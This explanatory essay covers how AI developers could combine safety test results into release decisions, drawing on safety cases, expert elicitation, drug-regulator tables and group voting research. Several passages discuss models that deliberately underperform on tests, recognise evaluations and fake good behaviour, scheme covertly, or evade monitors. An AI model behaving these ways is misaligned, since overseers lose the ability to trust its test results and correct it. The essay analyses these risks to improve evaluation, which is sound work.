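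Developers do find broken legs, meaning unusual facts that a formula doesn't account for. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, for example, the name of a setting gave away the number of right answers. A formula would have kept counting the scores because it had no check for leaked answers. Developers can add a check once they know about such a problem, but finding the first case requires a person who is looking for problems.

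### Applying the findings to model releases

Most of these studies had dozens or hundreds of similar cases with known outcomes. But an AI developer releases only a few models a year, each different from the last, and nobody has seen the catastrophes that the tests are meant to predict. Nobody can therefore calculate how well formulas or experts predict them.

Defenders of formulas reply that these conditions also impair experts' judgment. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about intuition, concluded in 2009 that people develop skilled intuition only where there are regular patterns and enough feedback to learn them. An experienced release committee has neither for catastrophes. Its members may be confident because many past releases went well, but if each release had a 1% chance of disaster, there would still be about an 82% chance that 20 releases all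 went well.

This reply removes a reason to trust the experts, but it doesn't show that the formula is accurate, because the formula's designers had no feedback either. The formula's remaining advantage is consistency, which is only useful if its measures track risk.

Kuncel and colleagues also argue that having few cases doesn't rule out a formula, because experts can set the weights from earlier research or their own judgement. They argue that changing circumstances don't rule one out either, because a weighted sum still predicts well when the right weights change moderately. It would fail if a high score on a measure went from good to bad, but they say nobody has observed this in hiring.

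A reversal is much easier to imagine with AI. If a model can't control what it writes in its reasoning, finding few signs of trouble there is reassuring. If it can, clean reasoning may be what a model with something to hide would write. Astra had more control over its reasoning than its predecessor did, so a weight that suited the older model might be misleading for Astra. Job candidates can also hide their faults, but they don't get much better at it every few months.

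The studies also mostly measured how well each method ranks people. When critics objected to this, Dawes replied that most social choices involve picking the best from a set of options. That is a good answer for university admissions, which have a fixed number of places, but a release decision also requires an absolute standard. The evidence for using a formula is therefore stronger for choosing between versions A and B than for deciding whether either is safe enough.

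One of Dawes' examples is closer to a release decision, because the decision-makers had no outcomes to learn from. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, and civil liberties groups objected. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should and shouldn't do, then had ballistics experts rate the available bullets for stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones. The winning bullet had more stopping power than the existing one and was less likely to injure, and all parties accepted it.

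This shows that a simple formula can settle a dispute over facts and values, but not that this formula was the best one available. All but eight of the bullets were worse than some other bullet on both stopping power and risk of harm, so any sensible weighting would have ranked one of those eight first. Asking policymakers and ballistics experts separate questions may have helped more than using equal weights.

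There is little direct evidence from AI. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) noted that little had been written about using expert elicitation, the formal collection of experts' judgements as probabilities, to assess AI risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes a way to do this that divides the work between people and calculation much as Dawes would. A risk model breaks a harmful scenario into parameters, such as the chance that an attacker completes one step. Experts estimate how each parameter changes as an AI model's benchmark results improve, then discuss and revise their estimates. Their combined estimates go into the risk model, which calculates the overall risk.

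The method depends on finding people who understand both the hazard and AI development. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants considered such people necessary for meaningful estimates but very rare. The participants saw promise in using language models to simulate experts, since recent work had found that the models' estimates correlated highly with human experts' estimates or with known answers. Some doubted that this would hold for highly technical and novel questions about AI risk. Agreement with human experts is weaker evidence than agreement with known answers, because a model trained on what experts write could repeat their mistakes.

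Nobody appears to have published the most useful test, in which a formula and a panel assess the same models before release and researchers compare both assessments with what happens later. Developers could begin with outcomes common enough to count, such as whether outsiders find a serious jailbreak within a month. Dawes similarly suggested that clinicians who distrusted formulas keep records of their own predictions. Poor predictions of jailbreaks would be a reason to doubt that a method can predict a catastrophe, though good ones would not prove that it can.

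### Rating the parts first

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019), in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, propose a middle course called the mediating assessments protocol, which keeps an overall judgement but postpones it. Decision-makers first choose a few important measures. People then rate each one using only the evidence about it, preferably as a number and without hearing the others' ratings. Once everyone can see all the ratings, the decision-makers discuss the choice as a whole. They can stop early if they find a deal-breaker, such as accounting fraud in a company they want to buy.

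Rating each test result separately is meant to keep an early impression from influencing later ratings. If a committee first hears that a model resists nearly every jailbreak, it may read an ambiguous monitoring result more generously. If it rates the monitoring result separately, the jailbreak result cannot influence that rating.

The best evidence for this comes from job interviews, where dozens of studies have found that structured interviews lead to more accurate decisions. In 1956 Kahneman, then serving in the Israeli Army, replaced interviewers' overall ratings of recruits with separate scores for six traits. A simple average of the six predicted performance better than the old ratings had. An intuitive judgement made after the scoring was also useful, and combining it with the average worked best. The evidence for strategic decisions is anecdotal. Members of a venture capital firm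 that adopted the protocol said that it saved time and improved several investments, but according to the article, measurable effects will take years to assess.

The last step of the protocol, the final intuitive judgement, is the weakest. Yu and Kuncel's psychologists also rated seven qualities before giving an overall rating, and the overall rating still predicted worse than a plain sum of the seven. The psychologists may not have kept the seven ratings as separate as the protocol requires. Even so, the best predictor in the army was also a combination, of the average score and the intuitive judgement. The evidence supports counting the final judgement alongside the scores, but not letting it replace them.

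Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony advise against explicit weights, partly because executives reject them. Such resistance doesn't show that weights make decisions worse. They also object that weights don't account for interactions among the measures. This matters more for AI, because if a model is hard to monitor, its other test results are less trustworthy. They recommend assessing make-or-break measures first, and for versions A and B that would probably mean starting with how well each can be monitored.

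The developer could have a separate team rate each of the four measures before anyone proposes a release. It could also calculate an equal-weight total of the ratings and require a committee that departs from the total to write down which fact the total leaves out. The ratings can't be fully independent, since nobody can interpret a low capability score without knowing whether the model was performing below its ability. The teams could still rate each result at face value and leave any correction for underperformance to the final discussion, where everyone can see how large it is.

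## How does a safety case combine evidence?

A safety case is a written argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writers set out the claims that would have to be true for the system to be safe, and use each test result to support one of those claims rather than adding the results together. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the method became formal practice in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, and engineers now use it for aircraft, cars and healthcare.

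Two 2024 papers, one led by Joshua Clymer and the other by Marie Buhl, were among the first to propose safety cases for frontier AI. Both cited the method's use in other industries, though Buhl's team acknowledged "little clarity" about what a case for a frontier model would look like. Google DeepMind has since made safety cases part of its framework. When one of its models reaches a Critical Capability Level, staff must add a safety case to the residual risk assessment, and a governance body reviews both before external release.

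### A small case for version B

The developer of version B could start from the top claim that offering the model to the public for six months, through the developer's own service and with the model's current safeguards, does not create an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. The developer has to specify the use, because the risk depends on who has access, and define "catastrophe" and "unacceptable". It then breaks the top claim into subclaims narrow enough to check.

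| Subclaim | Main evidence | Assumption | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices can't get enough help to make a biological weapon | Biological misuse tests (78) | Testers are at least as skilled as real attackers | A jailbreak that works on every question |
| Attackers can't get enough help for a catastrophic cyberattack | Cyber misuse tests (80) | Test targets resemble real ones | A tester uses B to break into a well-defended system |
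| B rarely goes beyond its instructions in dangerous ways | Instruction tests (79) | B acts the same way in tests and in use | Signs that B recognised the tests |
| Staff would catch those rare cases in time | Monitoring tests (79) | Staff respond to alerts quickly | A drill in which nobody reads an alert overnight |
| No other route leads to catastrophe | Expert review of hazards | The experts know how people will use B | A plausible plan for stealing the model |

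All five subclaims are necessary, so if one fails, the top claim has no support. The scores can't go into the argument as they stand, because a 78 for biological misuse doesn't show whether a novice could get dangerous help. The safety case would have to cite the results behind the score, such as how many hours paid testers needed to get past the safeguards, and explain why that would stop a novice. None of the four scores supports the fifth subclaim, and nobody would notice that gap from a weighted average.

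A result that supports none of the subclaims doesn't count. If version B refused 99% of requests for help with fraud, that would be good, but it would add nothing to this argument. Some results affect more than one subclaim. The monitoring result affects the third subclaim as well as the fourth, because testers rely on B's reasoning to judge its behaviour.

If the developer made the same case for version A, the first three subclaims would have stronger evidence, but the monitoring score of 43 might well defeat the fourth, and the other scores couldn't make up for it. Version A would also fail a floor of 60, but the safety case shows why the score matters, which suggests ways to fix the problem. The developer could add a monitor that doesn't depend on A's written reasoning, or narrow the top claim to a few vetted customers whose sessions staff can review in full. If neither works, the developer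 has no good argument that version A is safe, although this doesn't prove that it is dangerous.

A defeater is a reason to doubt part of the argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes three types. A critic can rebut a claim directly, for example by showing that a novice did get a working recipe from version B. A critic can undermine the evidence, perhaps by finding that the grader marked harmful answers as refusals. Or a critic can accept the evidence but deny that it supports the claim, for instance because all the test requests were in English. Barrett and colleagues use Assurance 2.0, a method in which an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it attacks, and every claim above it, unsupported.

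### A case built on safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) develops an argument like the one in the first row of the table in much more detail. It describes a hypothetical developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. Since the developer can't argue that the model lacks this ability, it argues that the model, with safeguards, does not raise expected harm above a threshold *T*.

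Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. A paid red team then tries to get past the safeguards and have those requests answered, while the developer records how long this takes. Banning testers' accounts would interrupt the testing, so the developer instead tells testers when it would have banned them. For each of these bans, it adds to their total the time a real attacker would lose, as estimated by a separate team.

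The developer turns these times into an estimate of harm:

expected yearly harm = *a* × *D* × average chance of success

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the average damage from a successful one. The chance of success is an average over attackers who persist for different lengths of time. Clymer and colleagues assume that safeguards reduce this chance only by using up attackers' time.

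Suppose 20 novices a year each spend 60 days on an attack that would kill 10,000 people if it worked. Each has a 0.01% chance of success without AI and a 1% chance with an unprotected model, so the expected deaths are 20 and 2,000 a year. If getting past the safeguards takes 50 of the 60 days, a novice has the equivalent of only 10 days with an unprotected model. If that gives a 0.05% chance of success, the expected deaths are 100 a year, 80 more than without AI. The model passes if the threshold *T* is 100 added deaths a year.

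The developer also has to show that the claim will stay true after release. In the example case, the red team keeps working, and the developer promises to fix any serious weakness within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated the effect of a jailbreak that defeated every safeguard at once. Risk took three months to rise above the threshold, because a novice would still need a long time to carry out an attack. A one-month response would therefore be fast enough, given the parameters they chose. They acknowledge that the argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, and that they have no answer for attacks that take only a few days.

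The evidence for the most basic claims in this argument is often just "expert assessment". Experts judge whether the requests are representative, whether the estimates are cautious, and whether the model could cause this class of harm in any other way. The safety case still depends on judgement, but it divides that judgement into questions small enough for different specialists to check.

It also shows which judgements have become outdated. One premise is that language models do not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That may have been reasonable in May 2025, but a developer would need fresh evidence for it now that, in nearly every run of some tests, a model like Claude Mythos 5.2 considers that it might be in an evaluation. The case's second reason not to worry is that even if a model had bad goals of its own, they would be unlikely to include helping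 novices cause this particular harm. That reason doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

### A case built on a limit

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its top claim is that the model is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed the safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They called it unusually explicit about its structure but found serious problems with it.

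DeepMind's argument has two steps. The first is that a misaligned model inside the company would need both basic awareness of its situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. The second is that, according to DeepMind's tests, Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. The second step has some protection against error, because lacking either ability would be enough. The first step has no such protection, so if a model could cause severe harm without great stealth, a poor stealth score would no longer be reassuring.

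The reviewers challenged the first step by citing two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, one change that passed ordinary checks caused the damage, though nobody involved was hiding anything.

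CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's losses fall short of the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which includes losses above $1 billion. The reviewers chose their own definition because DeepMind's case doesn't give one. DeepMind has elsewhere described severe harm as enough to "significantly harm humanity", and neither accident clearly meets that standard. The reviewers are still right that DeepMind needed more evidence for this step. DeepMind supported it with a short comparison to human employees, whom ordinary oversight has usually stopped from sabotaging companies.

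The reviewers also found a gap between the tests and the second step. They thought the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack such stealth in real use. They judged the awareness results the same way. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it as research. DeepMind's current framework requires a safety case only for models that have reached a critical level, so many future cases will probably have to rely on safeguards, as Clymer and colleagues' case does.

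### Putting a number on confidence

Suppose the developer of version B is 95% sure of each of its five subclaims. If the subclaims are independent, the developer can be only 77% sure that all five are true (0.95⁵). That figure would fall to 75% if no two subclaims could be false at once, and rise to 95% if they could only be false together. To be 95% sure of the top claim with independent subclaims, the developer would have to be about 99% sure of each one.

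The difference between 77% and 95% can matter a great deal, because much of the risk may come from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula for this, in which *P* is confidence in the argument:

overall risk = *P* × risk if the argument is right + (1 − *P*) × risk if it is not

Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.01% if the safety case's argument is right and 2% if it is wrong. If we are 95% confident in the argument, the overall risk is about 0.11%, and more than 90% of that risk comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. If we are only 77% confident, the overall risk is about 0.47%.

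Each additional claim that a safety case depends on lowers confidence in its conclusion, but a backup safeguard can raise it. If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together 0.01% of the time. If the same cause always disables both, they fail together 1% of the time, so the second adds nothing. If a shared cause accounts for a tenth of each safeguard's failures, they fail together about 0.11% of the time, 11 times as often as if their failures were independent. A developer that relies on two safeguards should therefore test whether one jailbreak can defeat both.

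Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to calculate confidence in one small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, the claim that the developer would take the model offline within seven days if a new type of AI-enabled attack appeared. Staff would have to detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within five more days, and shut down the model within one day after that. With illustrative estimates for each step, overall confidence was about 22% if the steps were independent and could be as low as zero if they were not. To reach 95%, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the argument's seven components.

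The calculation also puts careful authors at a disadvantage. If an author writes out a previously hidden assumption and is 98% sure of it, the calculated confidence falls by 2%, even though the argument is no weaker.

NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 proposed methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They knew of little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results in practice. Supporters usually demonstrated a method on one example where the answer looked plausible, without running an experiment or checking the method against past cases. Graydon and Holloway therefore changed the examples and found implausible answers.

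In one example, confidence that a system was safe depended partly on confidence that its list of hazards was complete. Cutting confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered confidence in safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Methods that average confidence across claims have another problem, which is that splitting a claim can change the result. Two claims held with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger claim into ten smaller ones at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. The study's later journal version concluded that such methods needed more validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

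Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, reply that reviewers should calculate confidence only after checking that the argument is logically sound and then looking for defeaters. Reviewers would reject a case with 0.01% confidence in its list of hazards before calculating anything. Bloomfield and Rushby also no longer recommend multiplying confidences as a general rule, because the right formula depends on how the claims relate to each other. The table shows their results for three claims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

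| How the three claims support the conclusion | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|
| All must be true, with no assumption about how they are related | At least 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before (89% and 95% for the later two, if the earlier ones hold) | 76% |
| Each covers a separate, equal share of the concerns | 85% |
| They address the same concerns and overlap completely | 90% |
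| They address the same concerns in independent ways | 99.7% |

This answers the objection that one formula can't suit every argument, but it leaves a lot of freedom to whoever writes the safety case. The same three estimates can give 55% or 99.7%, depending on a judgement about how the claims relate. Bloomfield and Rushby dismiss the example of splitting a claim into ten as contrived, because ten smaller tests would each deserve less confidence than one large test. Their reply works if the writers honestly lower their estimates, but writers who want a high number have a reason not to.

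One of their examples also gives an odd result. Testing makes a reviewer 95% confident that a program has no unreachable code, and a separate analysis gives 90% confidence in the same claim. If the two methods are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. But if the reviewer is only 90% sure that the methods are different enough, the formula gives 89.5%, which is less than testing alone. Extra evidence that agrees with the first result shouldn't make anyone less confident. By the formula for complete overlap, the answer should be at least 95%.

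Both sides agree on a more limited use for the numbers. Barrett, Fox and colleagues found it hard to get credible absolute figures, but concluded that estimating them could improve a case. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the numbers to compare arguments and decide where more work would help. Suppose the developer of version B is 80% sure of the monitoring subclaim and 97% sure of each of the other four, for a product of 71%. Raising confidence in the monitoring subclaim to 90% would lift the product to 80%, while raising confidence in one of the others to 99% would lift it only to 72%. Working on monitoring would still be sound advice if all the estimates were a few points off.

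In interviews cited by Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 13 of 19 people who work on safety cases had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. To make estimates easier to repeat, Barrett and colleagues had language models play the experts in a Delphi exercise, a structured way of collecting and revising estimates. Other people could then rerun the exercise and inspect the reasoning, though this would not guarantee that the estimates were correct.

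A frontier developer also has no agreed standard for how much confidence is enough. The car and aircraft software industries have standards that match the rigour of the work to the level of risk, but Barrett and colleagues knew of no equivalent for frontier AI. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found more generally that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often fit poorly with established risk management.

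### Arguing toward a fixed conclusion

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aerospace company BAE Systems had drawn up the aircraft's safety case with a Ministry of Defence team, and the company QinetiQ had been the independent adviser. An official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers, as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

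The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry's report, quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books). The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they were documenting a conclusion they already held. In *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) later listed other faults in military safety cases of the time, including excessive length, obscure language and too little input from the people who operated the equipment, which resulted in "paper safety" at the expense of real safety.

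An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. It has invested heavily in a model before anyone writes the case, and if earlier releases caused no catastrophe, that can encourage the same belief that the model is safe anyway. These pressures can also distort a score, because people can choose favourable weights. But they can distort an argument more easily, because its writers can find a plausible explanation for each bad result.

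Haddon-Cave's inquiry recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" so that their authors would look for danger instead of assuming safety. Clymer's 2024 paper briefly suggested that AI developers have reviewers read a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. Neither point shows that reading two opposing arguments is a bad idea. The reviewers of DeepMind's case wrote three such counter-cases. They argued in one that DeepMind had not ruled out that the model deliberately underperformed on the tests, and in another that human overseers get tired of alerts and can't keep up with the volume of a model's work.

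Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend that the people writing a safety case argue as strongly as they can that the system is safe, while other people try to defeat the argument. Team members should challenge the case first, then colleagues who didn't work on it, and finally outsiders. Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. A reviewer attributed the discovery partly to having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

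One weakness of the comparison with a court is that opposing biases are unlikely to cancel out when one side has much more information. Prosecutors can usually obtain evidence that the defence would prefer to keep private, but the outside reviewers of DeepMind's case mostly had to work from published documents. DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers never saw a description of exactly which system the case covered or which staff would use it.

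Feakins and colleagues propose a deeper change, starting the safety case when development starts. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not just because it didn't crash in tests. Much of the work on AI safety cases instead starts with a finished model and relies on testers having found nothing seriously wrong.

Aircraft engineers can explain why a stronger part makes an engine safer, but nobody can reliably predict a frontier model's behaviour from how its developer trained it. A safety case for AI will therefore have to rely more on tests than one for aircraft does. Some design decisions could still provide evidence. If a developer leaves dangerous biology out of the training data, for example, a low score on a biology test is less likely to be the result of deliberate underperformance.

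Starting early would also leave more time for criticism. One round of review of DeepMind's case took six people three months and about four person-months of work, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after first warning that the model might have reached the Critical level. Reviewers who see a case only once the model is ready may have time to find a defeater but not to check whether the developer's answer to it is adequate.

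## How should a group decide from a full set of results?

In late aggregation, a group has to turn a safety case or a set of scores into one decision. Drug regulators have decades of experience with this, and their results also lack a common unit. For example, they have to weigh months without tumour growth against rates of severe infection.

### Tables for drug approval

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds it safe and effective. Every drug can cause harm, so "safe" means that the benefits outweigh the risks. FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) describes the table that reviewers fill in to make this judgement. The table's four rows cover the condition, the treatments already available, the drug's benefits, and its risks along with ways to manage them. In each row, reviewers put the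 evidence and its uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in another. They then write an overall conclusion.

The table has no weights, so reviewers have to judge how much each benefit matters, how much uncertainty to accept, and whether the benefits are worth the risks. The first two rows give them the context for these judgments. The FDA may accept more risk or uncertainty in a drug for a serious disease that has no good treatment than in one for a mild disease that has several. The same trial results could therefore justify approving one drug and rejecting another.

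An AI developer that copied this table would need two rows that safety tests can't fill, one on the need the release would meet and one on what people can already do with existing models. The second row is open to abuse, because a developer can nearly always point to a rival's model that is almost as dangerous. But if a committee is going to consider rivals anyway, it should have to write down how much they affected its decision.

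The European Medicines Agency (EMA) uses a more numerical display called an effects table. EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project* (2014) illustrates it with vandetanib, a drug for thyroid cancer. These are the main figures:

| Effect | Placebo | Vandetanib |
|---|---|---|
| Median time until the cancer grew or the patient died | 19.3 months | 30.5 months |
| Patients whose tumours shrank substantially | 13% | 45% |
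| Severe diarrhoea | 2.0% | 10.8% |
| Severe heart-rhythm problems | 1.0% | 13.4% |
| Severe infections | 36.4% | 49.8% |

Another column lists the doubts. The trial had not shown that patients lived longer, perhaps because it was too early to tell, and the follow-up was short for a drug that patients take for a long time. The last column lists possible responses, such as limiting the drug to aggressive disease with symptoms, exploring a lower dose, and running another study after approval.

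For every 100 patients, the drug shrank 32 more tumours and caused about 35 additional severe side effects of these three kinds. A rule that counted each event equally would reject the drug, but European regulators approved it for patients with symptoms and aggressive disease. The table doesn't settle how many infections a shrunken tumour is worth, but anyone who disagrees with the approval can see which numbers to dispute.

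EMA tried the table on nine products in 2013, and the reviewers who used it gave mostly positive feedback. This shows that they found it useful, but not that it improved their decisions. For new applications, EMA's *Assessment templates and guidance* now directs its committees to use a template that includes the table. In that template, EMA (2025) asks for each rate as both a percentage and a number out of a total, with a note beside it on the strength of the evidence.

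### Why neither agency requires a formula

Both agencies considered weighted scores. FDA's *Structured Approach to Benefit-Risk Assessment in Drug Regulatory Decision-Making* (2013) objected that setting the weights takes many judgements that are "at best debatable and at worst arbitrary", and that a complex model would hide those judgements from the public. It also argued that such models best suit yes-or-no decisions, whereas many approvals depend on conditions, such as a warning on the label or monitoring after launch.

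The objection about hidden judgements is weak because a committee's unstated weights are even harder to see. The point about conditions is much stronger and applies directly to AI, because a developer can also add safeguards or restrict access.

EMA's *Report of the CHMP Working Group on Benefit-Risk Assessment Models and Methods* (2007) considered multi-criteria decision analysis in more detail. The working group liked that reviewers using the method have to discuss their weights and can test how much the answer depends on them. But it worried that reviewers would rely too much on the total, that a simple weighted sum leaves out the uncertainty in each figure, and that companies and regulators would argue over weights instead of drugs. Building a model for each product would also take a lot of time. The group concluded that expert judgement should remain "the cornerstone" of the evaluation,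 with clearer written criteria.

Later methods can carry uncertainty through to the total, so that objection is weaker now, but the workload remains. EMA's *Regulatory and methodological standards to improve benefit-risk evaluation of medicines* (2014) reports a compromise in which the table is enough for clear cases and a numerical model might help when the balance is marginal. At the workshop it describes, patients and health professionals who tried software that turns preferences into weights found it hard to value each outcome independently of the others.

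These are mostly arguments about clarity and effort. They don't contradict the finding that formulas often predict better than experts, because the agencies didn't compare the accuracy of the two. The compromise seems about right for a developer. Calculating totals under many weights is worth an afternoon's work in a marginal case like versions A and B, which score 80 and 79 on an equal-weight average, but it isn't needed for a model that is excellent or dreadful on every test.

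### Voting on the parts or on the whole

People can see the same table of results and still disagree about what to decide. The FDA points out that two experts can agree on everything a drug does but disagree on whether its risks are acceptable. Groups often settle such disagreements by voting, and what they vote on can change the decision.

Say that a developer will release a model only if its safeguards work and the model is well behaved. Three reviewers have studied all the evidence:

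| | Safeguards work? | Well behaved? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions for release and still rejects the release. The model is therefore released if the chair takes a vote on each condition and draws the conclusion from the results, but not if the chair asks only about release.

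Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. One majority can find that a contract was valid, and another that the defendant's conduct would break such a contract, while most of the judges think that the defendant is not liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, called this the discursive dilemma and showed that it is not limited to majority voting. They proved that no method of combining yes-or-no judgements on connected questions can meet three conditions and always give a complete and consistent set of group judgements, including everything that follows from them. The method must work for any combination of consistent individual views, treat all members equally, and settle every question by the same rule, using only the members' views on that question.

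The conflict can get much worse with more claims. The safety case for version B had five necessary subclaims. If five reviewers each reject a different one, every subclaim passes by four votes to one, but all five reviewers oppose release.

A group can escape the dilemma only by giving something up. Its members could discuss the evidence until their views fit a pattern that keeps majority votes consistent. List and Pettit cite a proof that votes stay consistent if an odd number of members can stand in a row so that, on every question, those who say yes are all at one end. The group could also give one member more power than the others, such as a veto. Or it could treat some questions as prior, vote only on those, and accept what the results imply for the rest.

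The last option appeals to anyone who wants reasons for a decision, but it is also the more permissive one. The table illustrates the difference with three reviewers who each judge any one claim correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. It gives the chance that they release the model.

| | Vote on each claim | Vote on release |
|---|---|---|
| Two claims, both true | 80% | 70% |
| Two claims, one false | 9% | 7% |
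| Five claims, all true | 58% | 25% |
| Five claims, one false | 7% | 2% |

Voting on each claim approves more safe models and more dangerous ones than voting on the release itself. If safe models and models with one false claim were equally common, then with two claims, voting on the release would be better whenever a dangerous release is more than four times as bad as a needless delay. With five claims, the threshold is about seven times. For catastrophic risks the ratio is surely far higher, so the group should vote on the release. For a product fault that staff can fix in a week, the ratio may not be that high. Reviewers read the same test results and will often make the same mistakes, which changes the percentages. Even then, voting on each claim would never be the stricter method when every claim is necessary for release.

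The group should also record votes on the claims, because staff can't tell what to fix from a majority vote against release alone. In the first example, Reviewer 2 wants better behaviour and Reviewer 3 wants better safeguards, and the developer can work on both.

Asking for probabilities instead of yes or no also removes much of the conflict. If "yes" stood for 90% confidence and "no" for 20%, the reviewers' average confidence in each claim would be 67%. If the claims are independent, multiplying these two averages gives 44% confidence that both are true. Multiplying each reviewer's own two figures first, then averaging the three results, gives 39%. Both numbers are too low to justify releasing a frontier model. The majority for each claim looked solid only because a yes-or-no vote doesn't record how strongly the dissenter disagreed.

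### Facts that only one member knows

We have assumed so far that all the reviewers know the same things, but in practice the biologist has read the biology transcripts and the security engineer has read the attack logs. Psychologists have studied this situation since 1985, when Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose one of three invented candidates for student president. One candidate had eight good points, and each rival had four. When every student received all the facts, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, each student saw only a few of that candidate's good points, although the four together had every fact. About 18% of those groups chose the best candidate.

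Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because the best option is visible only to a group that pools what its members know. Groups can miss that option partly because facts known to more members are more likely to come up. In a group of four, if each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact everyone knows comes up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact only one person knows. *Quality of group decisions by board members*, a hidden-profile experiment, attributes the failure to confirmation bias, which makes groups stick with the option that most members preferred before they started talking.

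A meta-analysis by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012) combined 65 such studies. Groups talked far more about facts that everyone had than about facts that only one member had. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information. Groups that discussed more of their unshared facts made better decisions.

These experiments exaggerate the danger in some ways. Most used students, invented problems and a single short meeting, while a release committee has written reports and, usually, more time. But the facts are divided among the committee's members in the same way. For example, four reviewers might all know that version A resists jailbreaks very well. Each also knows of one situation, unknown to the others, in which its monitors miss sabotage: at night, in long sessions, in languages other than English, or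 when the model works through other agents. Each reviewer then has one small reservation and a strong reason to approve. Only a group that combined the four reservations would see that the monitoring doesn't work.

Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012) argue in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* that a group can do better than its members only if it discusses and processes information intensively enough and without bias. A longer meeting therefore helps little if people spend it repeating what they all already knew.

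A developer also should not assume that a committee will be cautious. *A meta-analysis of whether groups make more risky or more cautious decisions* covered 33 articles and found that groups tended overall to choose more risk than individuals do.

### The Challenger launch

Sometimes nobody at the meeting knows the missing facts. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA against launching Challenger the next morning. Freezing weather was forecast, and they feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. After NASA managers challenged the evidence, Thiokol's managers conferred privately and withdrew the advice. A seal failed after launch, and all seven people on board died.

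O-rings had suffered damage on earlier flights at temperatures from 53°F (12°C) to 75°F (24°C). The managers looked at those flights and saw no clear link between damage and temperature. The presidential commission that investigated the accident pointed out that the managers had left out the flights without damage.

Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley (1989) analysed all 23 earlier flights with usable records. All four flights below 65°F had damage, compared with 3 of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest would be about 0.4%. Using their model, they estimated that the risk of a catastrophic seal failure was at least 13% at the launch temperature of 31°F (−1°C), and that waiting for 60°F would have cut it to about 2%. The 13% estimate is uncertain because Challenger's launch was 22 degrees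 colder than any before it, but a committee could have decided to wait without knowing the exact risk.

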